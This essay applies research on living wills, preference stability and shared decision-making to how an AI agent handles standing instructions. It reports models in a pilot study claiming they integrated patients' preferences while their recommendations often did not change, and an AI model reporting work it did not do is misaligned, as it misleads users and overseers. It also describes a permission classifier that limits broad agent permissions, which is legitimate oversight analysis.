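*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported on SUPPORT, a major attempt to make care reflect patients' wishes. The researchers first observed 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses and found that only 47 per cent of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart.

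They then ran a trial with 4,804 patients at five American teaching hospitals, randomly assigning doctors in groups. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chances of survival. A specially trained nurse met repeatedly with patients, relatives and staff to find out what the patients wanted and to encourage planning.

The intervention did not improve care. In the intervention group, 40 per cent of patients discussed their wishes about CPR with a doctor, compared with 37 per cent in the control group. Patients in both groups spent about the same number of days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. Doctors may have become slightly better at knowing who did not want resuscitation, but the difference could be due to chance.

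*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* examines eleven explanations for the failure. Perhaps doctors found the nurses too easy to ignore, or the intervention was too polite. It may also have been a more basic mistake to try to improve decisions one patient at a time, when hospital routines determine much of what happens. The contrast with the British trial on heavy bleeding is suggestive, because each woman in that trial could hand the gynaecologist a written list of her priorities as they were about to choose a treatment. But that choice was also much less urgent, and the women could speak for themselves.

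### Five conditions for a living will

SUPPORT tested conversations with people who were already very ill. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argued in *Enough* that public policy should stop promoting living wills. They set out five conditions that a system of living wills would have to meet, and found evidence against each.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People write living wills | About 18% of Americans had one. In a study of dialysis patients, all thought it a good idea, but only 35% had done it |
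| They know what they will want | Almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed over periods as short as two years |
| They can state it clearly | Standard forms confuse people. Asked what their own living will says, most can answer only that they don't want to be "a vegetable" |
| The document reaches whoever decides | Of 182 hospital patients who had completed one, 16% had it in their charts |
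| Those people understand and follow it | Relatives who consulted the living will predicted the patient's choices no better than relatives without it |

The remark about being a vegetable comes from Schneider's own informal questioning, but most of the other evidence comes from published studies. Later research on intensive care supports the same conclusion. Sviri and colleagues cite a study of patients aged 80 or over in 24 Canadian units, which found that having an advance directive made little difference to the use of life-sustaining treatment.

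Software can easily deal with two of these problems. An agent can ask for an instruction during ordinary work, when the user has a reason to give one, and save it where the agent will find it. The other three problems have more to do with people and language.

Wording affects instructions about the future at least as much as it affects present choices. Fagerlin and Schneider describe an experiment in which 201 elderly people considered three descriptions of the same treatment. They accepted it 12 per cent of the time when the description was negative, 18 per cent when it used the wording of an existing directive and 30 per cent when it was positive, and 77 per cent of them changed their minds at least once. A standing instruction carries any effect the wording had when it was given into every later decision.

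More elaborate forms did not solve the problem, and each version gave up some of the advantages of the one before. Early living wills were too general to settle anything. The next forms covered particular treatments, which required patients to judge more situations than they could understand. Later forms collected broad statements of values, and someone else had to work out the answer from them.

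Living wills often failed even when doctors did not intend to ignore them. In research by Joan Teno and others, which Fagerlin and Schneider discuss, doctors and families did not consider the document relevant until the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then treatment looked pointless anyway. An agent told to "Book the cheapest option if money is tight" could have the same trouble, because it might not recognise when money had become tight.

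In a more encouraging result from their review, living wills helped emergency doctors who had never met the patients predict their wishes more accurately, but did not help the patients' own family doctors. A written instruction may be most useful to a reader who knows little else about the person. If so, it would be more useful to a newly installed agent than to one that has worked for the same user for years.

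### How long a preference lasts

Anyone who relies on a standing instruction assumes that the person who gave it still wants the same thing. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) points out that policies that promote advance directives rely on this assumption. Earlier reviews generally supported it, but they drew on studies in which researchers asked people about their preferences only twice, a short time apart.

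*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview. Changes tended to accompany shifts in health, mood or understanding of the prognosis.

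Their measure counts anyone who gave a different answer even once, so it will pick up carelessness as well as real change. Suppose that a patient's wish never changes, but that on any given day there is a 10 per cent chance of the patient giving the opposite answer because of tiredness or a misread question. Two interviews would disagree 18 per cent of the time:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

With five interviews, the chance of at least one disagreement would be 41 per cent:

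1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.41

The more often people are interviewed, the more their wishes seem to change, even when only their answers vary. An agent therefore needs to know whether a new answer reflects a changed wish. If it does, the agent should discard the old answer. If it doesn't, today's answer is no better than last month's, and the agent should find out why they differ before relying on either.

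Some researchers hope that broad priorities last longer than opinions about particular treatments. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61 per cent gave extending life the same importance throughout, while at least 80 per cent did so for each of five other priorities, including comfort and independence. Part of the difference arises because most people rated those five as important every time, which leaves less room for change. Murali and colleagues found that goals and treatment preferences were about equally unstable. Priorities are therefore worth recording more because they help in situations nobody foresaw than because they last.

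The latest answer is also not always the most considered one. Fagerlin and Schneider recount a study of 18 women preparing for natural childbirth. Before labour, their views on anaesthesia and avoiding pain were fairly stable. During active labour they gave more weight to avoiding pain, and afterwards they again leaned towards going without anaesthesia next time. A doctor would have to follow what a woman says during labour, because she can speak for herself. But her earlier instruction wasn't simply a mistake, since she later returned to something like it.

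People also have trouble noticing that their views have changed, according to Fagerlin and Schneider. An agent therefore can't rely on users to update their old instructions.

### Talking in advance

Conversation might work better than documents, but the evidence on whether it makes surrogates more accurate is mixed. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found five studies in which planning or hearing the patient's views made surrogates more accurate. In one, of 300 pairs, surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the patient had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. But another study, of 2,750 couples, found that surrogates were less likely to be uncertain after a discussion but no less likely to be wrong.

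That combination is worrying, because a surrogate who says "I don't know" invites the doctor to look further. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80 per cent of 667 older people in Switzerland felt they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well. Participants' answers were right between 35 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the question, although those who felt surer were right more often.

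The quality of the conversation may explain some of the mixed results. In a study by James Tulsky and others, doctors who knew they were being recorded discussed advance directives with patients for a median of 5.6 minutes. Patients spoke for 1.7 of those minutes. The doctors asked mainly about hopeless cases and very hopeful ones, and said little about the uncertain cases in between, where a family would most need guidance.

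### The defence of advance planning

Defenders of advance planning accept much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*, argue that its purpose should be to prepare patients and surrogates to make good decisions when the time comes. On this view, a directive may succeed even if it doesn't settle a decision years ahead. They advise patients to choose a surrogate, to keep clarifying their values, and to say how much leeway the surrogate has to depart from their stated wishes. Sudore calls directives "just one piece of the advance care planning puzzle" in a news release from her university (UCSF, 2010).

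Many patients seem to want to give that leeway. Fagerlin and Schneider report that in two large studies, over 70 per cent preferred to leave the final decision on resuscitation to their family and doctor, even if this meant departing from their own stated preferences.

Planning may also help families in ways that tests of accuracy don't measure. Wendler and Rid found that knowing the patient's wishes eased surrogates' distress, a real benefit to someone who might otherwise feel guilty for years. Fagerlin and Schneider argue that a document which comforts people without making them more accurate "deceives them into confidence". The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply when the patient made their wishes clear.

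Newer advice is to repeat planning over time. The National Academies' *Clinician-Patient Communication and Advance Care Planning* recommends conversations throughout adult life, starting with general values and becoming more specific with age. For people with dementia, Clayton and colleagues favour guidance to repeat the conversation every year, or whenever health or thinking noticeably changes.

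This answer is more persuasive for agents than for hospitals, because a patient in a coma can't take part in any decision, however well prepared they were, while an agent's user can usually be reached within hours. The standing instruction therefore only has to cover decisions that aren't worth messaging the user about.

### Permissions that cover almost everything

Many users of coding agents have already written very broad standing instructions. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing it to run certain shell commands without asking first. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do nearly anything the user could do on the computer. Five per cent of users allowed every such command. Another 43 per cent had rules that were almost as broad in practice, such as one allowing anything that runs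 through the programming language Python.

So nearly everyone who had written a rule (48 of the 49.5 per cent) had written one that allowed almost anything. The Python rule does this even though it names a single program, because a Python script can delete a folder or send its contents to a stranger as well as run a test.

Some of these users surely understood this and decided the convenience was worth the risk. Others probably just wanted the prompts to stop. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Someone who clicks that button at the fortieth prompt clearly wants fewer prompts, but may not have thought about Python at all.

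Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, suspends these very broad rules until the user switches to another mode, but keeps the narrower ones. Anthropic in effect treats a permission this broad as weak evidence of what the user would allow in a particular case. A doctor who questioned a sweeping living will would be making a similar judgment. The doctor might have no one left to ask, but auto mode goes back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

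### Scope, expiry and reasons to ask again

A usable standing instruction has to make clear which decisions it covers. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes a fit older woman who said, "I would never want to be on machines". When her interviewer asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she had a chance of returning to her usual health, she was no longer certain. She had probably been picturing a long decline with no hope of recovery, but her words covered far more than that.

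An agent can look for such gaps by testing a new instruction on a case near its edge. If a user says "Always buy the cheapest ticket", the agent might ask whether that includes a ticket with a seven-hour overnight wait. The agent should also record the reason for the instruction. A traveller who wants cheap tickets because an employer caps the budget may want something else on a family holiday, and an agent that knows the reason can see that the rule doesn't cover the holiday. The Python rule would be safer if it covered only the tests in one project, but the user would then see more prompts.

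An instruction also needs an expiry date, and the value of information helps to set one. Suppose a traveller has told the agent to buy cheap tickets but may now want flexibility. By the earlier ticket calculation, the agent should ask again once the probability that they want flexibility passes about 0.026 for an unchangeable ticket, or 0.5 for one that the traveller can change for a small fee.

To turn these probabilities into dates, the agent needs to know how quickly such preferences change. For illustration, suppose that they change as fast as the preferences about life support in Fagerlin and Schneider's review, with 29 per cent changing in two years, and at a steady rate. Then after t months

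q = 1 − 0.71^(t/24)

This passes 0.026 in just under two months and 0.5 in about four years. People's tastes in tickets may be far more stable than their views on ventilators, so a developer would have to measure the real rate. But at any steady rate, the instruction should expire much sooner for irreversible purchases, so a single expiry date for all of a user's permissions would be too late for some and needlessly early for others.

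Preferences often change because something has happened, so the agent also needs triggers for asking again before the date arrives. For the traveller, these might include a new job, a baby, an illness in the family, a fare far above the usual range or a complaint about the last booking. The time-limited trial used in intensive care is a model that combines a date with a trigger. Doctors and family agree to try a treatment for a set period, then look at how the patient has responded before deciding whether to continue.

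The agent should raise the subject itself when a trigger occurs. *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England* found that people liked the idea of planning, but even events such as serious illness generally didn't lead them to write a plan. A short message is often enough, such as "You told me in March to buy the cheapest fare. Your father is in hospital now. Do you want tickets you can cancel until he's home?" If the user says yes, the new instruction applies only until the father is home.

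Sometimes the user can't reply in time. Fagerlin and Schneider recommend powers of attorney over living wills partly because a surrogate knows more at the moment of decision than the patient could have known in advance. Before an eleven-hour flight, a business owner could likewise name a colleague to answer the agent's questions, and limit what the colleague can approve. The colleague may guess wrongly what the owner wants, as relatives often do for patients, but will know what has happened since the plane took off.

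## Turning stated values into a recommendation or an action

Knowing what someone values rarely settles which option to take. A traveller who would pay up to £50 to be able to cancel still needs someone to work out which of forty fares suits them best. When a patient wants help with that choice, *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* advises the doctor to restate the patient's priorities, recommend a treatment and ask whether the recommendation feels right. A doctor who isn't yet sure of the priorities should say so and ask more questions first.

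An agent could fit this into one message: "You'd pay up to £50 to be able to cancel, and you need to be home by Sunday night. I'd take the 4 pm flexible fare, which costs £40 more than the fixed one. Does that seem right?" The traveller can correct the priorities or the conclusion. If they accept the priorities but dislike the flight, they probably care about something they haven't mentioned, such as avoiding a particular airport.

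Some people make their own choice, and it may conflict with what they said earlier. The article tells doctors to point out the inconsistency and encourage more thought. A traveller who picks the fixed fare after all may have misread the conditions, or may have learned that the trip is now certain. Since the agent can't tell which, it should mention the conflict once and then buy whatever the traveller confirms. If it kept raising the conflict, it would be acting like the neurologist who recommended steroids until his patient said "Yeah".

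### Four doctors and one patient

Doctors disagree about how much further they should go. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four views of the doctor's role and how a doctor holding each view would advise the same woman. She is 43, has recently divorced and gone back to work, and has had surgery to remove a breast tumour that had not spread to her lymph nodes. Three of the doctors recommend radiation and the fourth only describes it, but all four take different positions on chemotherapy, for which the evidence was mixed at the time.

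The last column of the table applies the models to an AI agent, which the Emanuels did not do. In that column, the user's request is "Get me to Vienna for my cousin's wedding."

| Model | Assumption about the patient's values | Advice on chemotherapy | What an agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share them | Have it, because a few hard months are worth the possible extra years | Book the flight it considers best |
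| Informative | The patient already knows them | None. The doctor reports the conflicting studies and offers more information | List flights and trains with prices, times and refund rules, then book the user's pick |
| Interpretive | They are unclear or in conflict | Skip it, because she has too much else to deal with for a doubtful benefit | Ask questions, conclude that arriving rested matters more to the user than saving £60, and suggest the night train |
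| Deliberative | Discussion can improve them | Join a clinical trial, partly to help future patients | Ask the same questions, then argue that the user ought to care about emissions and take the train |

The Emanuels reject paternalism outside emergencies because doctors can no longer assume that patients share their idea of a benefit. An agent can justifiably be paternalistic in one other case, when a choice is small and the user can easily reverse it. But the paternalistic doctor also selects information that will encourage the patient to agree, and if an agent did this, it could learn nothing from the user's approval.

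The informative model is closest to the law of consent. Emanuel and Emanuel quote an American court's statement that exercising the right to refuse treatment "requires no one's approval". They think the model may suit a walk-in clinic, where doctor and patient meet only once. Its main weakness is that it assumes people have fixed values and know what they are. People also have desires about their own desires, which philosophers call second-order desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes, and an agent following the informative model would order the cigarettes.

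In the informative model, the doctor may not even make a recommendation, for fear of taking over the decision. The Emanuels argue that much of what people call shared decision-making, including the President's Commission's version, is really the informative model, because the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values. Under the later three-talk model, the doctor must make a recommendation when the patient wants one, which partly avoids this criticism.

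An interpretive doctor is most useful to someone whose wishes conflict. In one of the Emanuels' examples, a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia has decided against more chemotherapy if the disease returns. When it returns a few months before her first grandchild is due, she is no longer sure. A doctor who knows her might help her work out what she wants most, whereas a list of survival rates won't help her much.

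A hurried doctor may present his own values as the patient's, and a frightened patient may accept them. The Emanuels' own example may have this problem. Their interpretive doctor infers from the woman's divorce and new job that she has no room for chemotherapy, but another woman in her position might want every treatment available. An agent can reduce the risk by quoting the user's words beside its interpretation, so the user can see how much it has added.

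Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They argue that autonomy includes examining one's own values, and that people already expect doctors to argue against smoking. In their view, a doctor can persuade without imposing, since the patient still decides. Critics reply that doctors have no special knowledge of how to rank health against other goods, that a patient's treatment would depend on which doctor they saw, and that patients come for medical care, not moral discussion.

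These objections are stronger against an agent. The deliberative doctor discusses only values related to health, but an agent that books travel, manages savings and drafts messages to relatives has no such limit. Doctors' outlooks also vary, and patients can choose a doctor whose outlook they like, whereas one AI system may serve millions of people and push them all the same way. An agent should therefore probably argue about values only when the user invites it to, for example by asking "Am I being silly about this?" The interpretive model is a better default for a user who is torn, and the informative model is enough for one who knows what they want.

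### When the person says "you decide"

Some people would rather not choose. Neeraj Arora and Colleen McHorney surveyed just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions, and 69 per cent agreed that they preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites this survey and argues that patients should be able to hand decisions over to a doctor.

Other research suggests that sharing is more popular. *Patient preferences for shared decisions* reviewed 115 studies and found that in 63 per cent of the studies, most patients wanted to share decisions. This was true of 50 per cent of those from before 2000 and 71 per cent of later ones. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that patients more often wanted a passive role when asked about decisions in general than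 when asked about a specific treatment.

An average hides wide differences in how much people want to make their own treatment decisions. In *General healthcare preferences for people aged 50 and over in England*, Steel, Zaninotto and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 6,000 people in 2016 and 2017. On a scale from 0 (make the final decision oneself) to 10 (leave every treatment decision to the doctor), 17.3 per cent chose 0 or 1, 10.6 per cent chose 10, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between. More than one in ten respondents said they didn't know.

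People with less education scored 1.5 points higher on average than those with the most, after allowing for age, sex and health. Although this difference between groups is clear, it is a poor guide to individuals because scores varied so much within each group. If the scores followed a bell curve with the survey's standard deviation of 3.2, a randomly chosen person with low education would score higher than one with high education only about 63 per cent of the time. Steel and colleagues conclude that such patterns can help a doctor start the conversation but can't replace asking.

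The same person may also want different roles in different decisions. *Preferred problem solving and decision-making role in fertility treatment* surveyed 246 women who had been through an unsuccessful cycle of IVF. Only 2 per cent wanted to hand decisions about fertility treatment to the doctor, but 41 per cent wanted to do so for chest pain. The women knew a great deal about IVF and had strong feelings about it, whereas chest pain may be an emergency. *What role do patients prefer in medical decision-making?* (2021) surveyed 599 people in Portugal and found them more willing to let the doctor decide when the imagined illness threatened their life. An agent that records "this user likes to delegate" after one busy afternoon will therefore be wrong about whether the user wants to delegate many later decisions.

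The review of 44 studies found that about 60 per cent of patients got the role they wanted, and most of the others had wanted more say. But doctors can also give patients too much of the decision. In *Japanese cancer patient participation in and satisfaction with treatment-related decision-making*, one man who had to pick from a list of treatments described himself as "an ignorant person being forced to make a decision". *Cancer Patients’ Experiences of Burden when Involved in Treatment Decision Making* warns that patients can suffer when clinicians hold back their views to protect the patient's autonomy. It recommends that doctor and patient agree openly on who will do what.

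People who want someone else to make a decision may still want their own values considered. In interviews for *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, some people with Parkinson's disease wanted the doctor to make the final decision but still expected to hear the options, take part in the discussion and give their consent. In *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference*, 27.7 per cent of patients newly diagnosed with myeloma, a blood cancer, wanted to leave the final decision to the doctor but have their thoughts considered. In practice, the most common arrangement was to leave everything to the doctor.

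In the ticket example, this difference doubles the agent's average result. A traveller who says only "You decide" leaves the agent as uncertain as before, so it buys the flexible ticket and averages 4.8. If each traveller adds either "but my plans might change" or "but I'm definitely going", the agent can buy the right ticket every time and average 9.6. The traveller hands over the choice in both cases, so an agent that hears "You decide" can accept the job and still ask one question about outcomes. If the reply is "I really don't mind", the agent should choose the option that is easiest to undo, and tell the user what it chose and why.

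### Whether the answer changes anything

A system may ask good questions, repeat the answers accurately and still recommend what it would have recommended without them. Basu (2026) tested four language models for this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*. The test cases came from 98,759 notes written by health workers caring for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. A program picked out 69 notes that seemed to involve patients' preferences and turned some of them into 22 short case descriptions.

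The first phase used two of these cases. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a sentence from the patient, such as a wish for the safest option or the longest possible life. In each of the 104 trials, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

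Basu measured the size of each change with a value sensitivity index:

VSI = |A_value − A_control| / 4

Here A_value is the aggressiveness score when the patient states a preference, A_control is the score without one, and 4 is the range of the scale. A second measure, directional concordance, counts how many of the eight statements that should make treatment more or less aggressive moved the score in the right direction.

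| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average change, in points | VSI | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

In every usable trial where the patient had stated a preference, the model reported that it had acknowledged it. This is not very impressive, because the instructions told the models to integrate stated preferences into their reasoning, and the answer form included a true-or-false field for having done so. Since the models always reported acknowledging the preference, these reports didn't indicate how far the recommendation had moved. In the detailed results, the score had not moved at all in six of the seven misses.

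The changes were larger than the 3 to 7 per cent of the maximum possible reported in the paper's text. The paper's own index gives 13 to 27 per cent, and the smaller figures look like the result of dividing by 4 twice. Even the index understates some changes, because no model started at an end of the scale. When the patient put quality of life first, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 3 to 1, the lowest possible score, in both cases, but this counts as only 0.5 on the index. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could lower their scores by one point at most.

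There is also no right amount of change to compare these figures with. Someone with chest pain may need the same test whatever they value, so a model that recommended it every time would then be correct. The models rated their own recommendations, with no clinician to check them, and each trial ran only once. Basu calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with a panel of clinicians.

One of the 12 statements, "I trust your judgment; please tell me what to do", was close to "You decide". Three of the models did not change their scores in response, which is reasonable, since the patient had given no reason for more or less aggressive treatment. But it left each patient with the model's default. For the patient with chest discomfort, that was a score of 4 from GPT-5.2 and 2 from Claude and Gemini. The models may have used the scale differently, so the treatments could have been more alike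 than the scores. If the treatments did differ that much, a patient who hands over the decision gets a treatment that depends on which model the clinic uses.

In the second phase, Basu tried six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the chest case. Without them, the model's score moved in the expected direction for four of the eight statements. Two changes raised this to five. One made the model score each treatment against several criteria, and the other made it state its default leanings before considering the patient's preferences. Giving the model worked examples, or asking what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite values, produced larger shifts in the score, but not in the expected direction for any more statements. Telling it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average shift.

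The sixth change sent the recommendation to a second model acting as an ethics auditor. This had no effect, and couldn't have, because the researchers did not pass the auditor's comments back. None of the differences was statistically significant, and an improvement from four to five is a difference of one statement.

Developers could still use the basic method by changing one stated priority and checking whether an agent buys a different ticket. They should also test priorities that ought to make no difference, because an agent that changes its choice after every remark isn't using the answers well either.

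### When principals disagree

All of this assumes that only one person's values count. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe a 14-year-old boy who is short for no clear medical reason. Growth hormone would mean about two years of daily injections for little or no extra height. The boy might think even two centimetres worth it, while his doctor, his parents and the insurer may each weigh the matter differently. The researchers told GPT-4 to assess the case as the doctor, then as the insurance company, then as the parents, but not as the boy, and its assessments differed. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore decide whose values the model applies.

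In medical ethics, it is largely settled that an adult who is able to decide has the final say, though relatives may advise. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* also places patients' interests above those of society and science. The Emanuels mention a fifth model, the instrumental one, in which the doctor pursues some other goal and the patient's values are irrelevant. Their examples are two notorious experiments, including the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. They call it an aberration and don't discuss it as an ideal.

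A person who has the final say has the right to share it. In *Desire for Information and Preference for Participation in Treatment Decisions*, about 66 per cent of cancer patients at an Indian hospital wanted to share the decision with their family, and 13 per cent wanted to leave it to them. But an agent can't assume from someone's background that they want this. In *Family dynamics in a multi-ethnic Asian society*, 38 per cent of elderly kidney patients wanted to make the final decision alone, while only 27 per cent said they usually did.

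When relatives decide for a patient, substituted judgment gives them a common question (what would the patient have chosen?), which is better than a vote on what each of them prefers. Suppose three children are choosing care for their father:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | His own home | Care home | Cara's house |
| Ben | Care home | Cara's house | His own home |
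| Cara | Cara's house | His own home | Care home |

Two of the three children prefer their father's own home to a care home, two prefer a care home to Cara's house, and two prefer Cara's house to his own home. An agent that offered them the options two at a time could get any of the three results, depending on which pair it started with. Yu and colleagues note that voting has inherent limits of this kind and that group decisions may not reflect what any individual wants. Asking what the father would choose avoids this problem, though the children may still disagree about the answer.

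Medicine has less settled answers when a 14-year-old disagrees with his parents, or when an insurer won't pay for what an informed patient wants. Yu and colleagues consider it unresolved whose values should govern medical AI.

Conflicts between an employer and a user are harder still, because the rule that the patient comes first has no obvious equivalent. Suppose an employee asks her company's AI travel agent for a refundable ticket because her father is in hospital, but company policy allows only the cheapest fare. The employer is also a principal, and it is paying, so the agent can reasonably refuse as long as it tells her that the policy is the reason. It could also offer to ask her manager, or let her pay the difference herself. If it told her instead that the cheapest fare suited her best, it would be treating her values as irrelevant while appearing to advise her. Her reason for asking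 is also private. A doctor would generally have to keep it confidential, but an employer that owns the system may be able to read it, so the agent should warn her of this before she gives her reason.

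## What trials of shared decision-making measured and found

A patient can hear about every option, explain what matters to them and accept the doctor's recommendation, yet end up no better off than a patient whose doctor guessed what mattered. To test whether shared decision-making helps, researchers need a measure of a good decision. Counting cures isn't enough, because a preference-sensitive decision has more than one medically reasonable result. The table lists eight kinds of outcome that researchers use and adapts each to an AI agent that books travel.

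| Outcome | How medical researchers score it | What a developer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Share of factual questions answered correctly, from 0 to 100 | Whether the user knows if the ticket is refundable |
| Accurate risk perception | Whether the person's estimate of a probability matches the evidence | The user's estimate of how many in 100 travellers miss this connection, against the true figure |
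| Decisional conflict | How uninformed or unclear about their values people say they feel, from 0 to 100 | The same questions |
| Values-choice congruence | Share of informed people whose option fits what they say matters | What users would have chosen with the facts in front of them |
| Participation | Who made the decision, according to the patient | Who decided, and who the user wanted to decide |
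| Regret | Five questions, scored from 0 to 100, months after the decision | The same questions after the trip |
| Health | Symptoms and quality of life | How the trip went, including money and time lost |
| Use of care | Share of people having each treatment, and the cost | Share of each ticket type bought, and total spending |

Health outcomes are a weaker test of shared decision-making than of most medical care, because reasonable options often do about equally well on average. In the British trial on heavy bleeding, for example, the nurse's interview led to fewer hysterectomies without consistently affecting health. An agent's records would show spending and some of what happened on the trip, but somebody would have to ask the user about most other outcomes.

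### What decision aids improve

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the 2024 Cochrane review, pooled randomised trials covering 107,698 people and 71 different decisions. The usual-care figures below come from the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario's summary of the review, *Research Q1 Evidence Profile (Quantitative)*. A ratio of 1.75 means the outcome was 1.75 times as common with a decision aid.

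| Outcome | Usual care | Effect of a decision aid (margin of error) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 58.6 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 |
| Accurate risk perception | 24% | Ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 |
| Choice fits informed values | 28% | Ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 31.6 | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 28.8 | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 |
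| Clinician made the decision | 23% | Ratio 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 |
| Patient and clinician decided together | 36% | Ratio 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) | 23 |
| Regret, out of 100 | 15.6 | 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 |

The ratio for congruence is easier to understand with a starting point. Under usual care, 1,247 of 4,517 people (27.6 per cent) chose an option that fitted their informed values. With a decision aid, the expected share is

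27.6 × 1.75 ≈ 48 per cent

so about 20 more people in every 100 make a matching choice, with a margin of error from 12 to 31. About half still don't.

The same ratio can't apply everywhere. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* describes a trial in which 92.7 per cent of the comparison group made choices consistent with their values, compared with 94.2 per cent of those given the aid. An increase of 1.75 times would have put the second figure above 100 per cent. To estimate how much better questions would improve an agent's choices, a developer needs to know how often those choices already suit its users.

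Decision aids hardly changed the share of people who said they and their clinician had decided together, even though the practice is called shared decision-making. With the aids, about 6 fewer people in 100 said the clinician had decided, and about 10 more in 100 said they had decided themselves.

### How strong the evidence is

The reviewers rate the evidence on knowledge as high-certainty and that on congruence as moderate. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, reports that few of the trials measured congruence (21 of 209). RNAO also mentions signs of publication bias, so trials with disappointing results may never have been published. The size of the effect varied far more between trials than chance would explain. But poor-quality trials don't seem to explain the benefit, because the ratio rose to 1.96 when the reviewers left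 out three trials with a high risk of bias.

In 161 of the 209 trials, the reviewers couldn't tell whether patients and staff knew who had received the decision aid. Patients given a booklet to read would probably know, and people who know they received something extra may be more inclined to report feeling informed. Test scores are harder to inflate, but patients whose aid covered the tested facts had an advantage over those given usual care, which in some trials meant no information at all.

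Some of the gain in congruence may also really be a gain in knowledge. Researchers sometimes combine the two and count a success only when a person passes a knowledge test and also chooses in line with their values. Suppose that 80 per cent of people choose in line with their values with or without an aid, and that the aid raises the share who pass the test from 35 to 60 per cent. If passing the test has no bearing on how well people choose, then the combined scores are

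usual care: 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28

decision aid: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

These invented figures reproduce the review's result, even though the aid in the example didn't improve the match between anyone's choice and their values. A similar effect may explain why Massachusetts General Hospital, in an article on one of its own trials, states that decision aids do little to align treatment with patients' preferences. It would also fit with the much smaller benefit of values exercises tested alone, which prevented about four mismatches per 100 decisions. The combined score is still useful, because a choice that matches someone's values by luck isn't an informed one, but researchers should report its two parts separately.

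### When the question changes the answer

Researchers have no standard way to score how well a treatment matches a patient's values. In their 2012 survey of women treated for breast cancer, Sepucha and colleagues asked each woman to rate her goals. They then used a statistical model to predict from those ratings whether she had received a mastectomy or a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour. They counted a match when the prediction was right, as it was for 89 per cent of the women.

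That figure is less impressive than it looks. Of the 383 women in the analysis, 272 had a lumpectomy, so predicting a lumpectomy for everyone would have scored 71 per cent. The researchers also fitted the model to the operations the women had, so if surgeons had consistently steered one kind of woman towards the wrong operation, the model would have counted those operations as matches. The women's average score on the knowledge test was 52.7 per cent. Only 57 per cent knew that survival is the same after either operation, so many of the women whose treatment matched their goals didn't know a basic fact about it.

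It is also hard to know when to ask about values. Before people use a decision aid, they may not understand the options well enough to answer, and afterwards the aid may have influenced their answers. A patient who is already leaning towards surgery may rate fast relief a 10 and avoiding complications a 2, which makes surgery appear to match their values perfectly. An exercise that only taught people to justify their first impression would then look successful.

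Asking the comparison group the same questions makes the test fairer, but it also takes that group through part of the exercise. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by questioning only half of each group beforehand and comparing the two halves at the end. They can also offer people a choice that the exercise didn't cover, much as the GATE researchers did with new cases, and check whether the earlier ratings predict what people choose.

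### Feeling sure and feeling regret

Scores for decisional conflict avoid this circularity because people report how they feel. But someone can feel sure and be wrong. For example, the heart patients who believed that stenting would prevent a heart attack may have felt no conflict.

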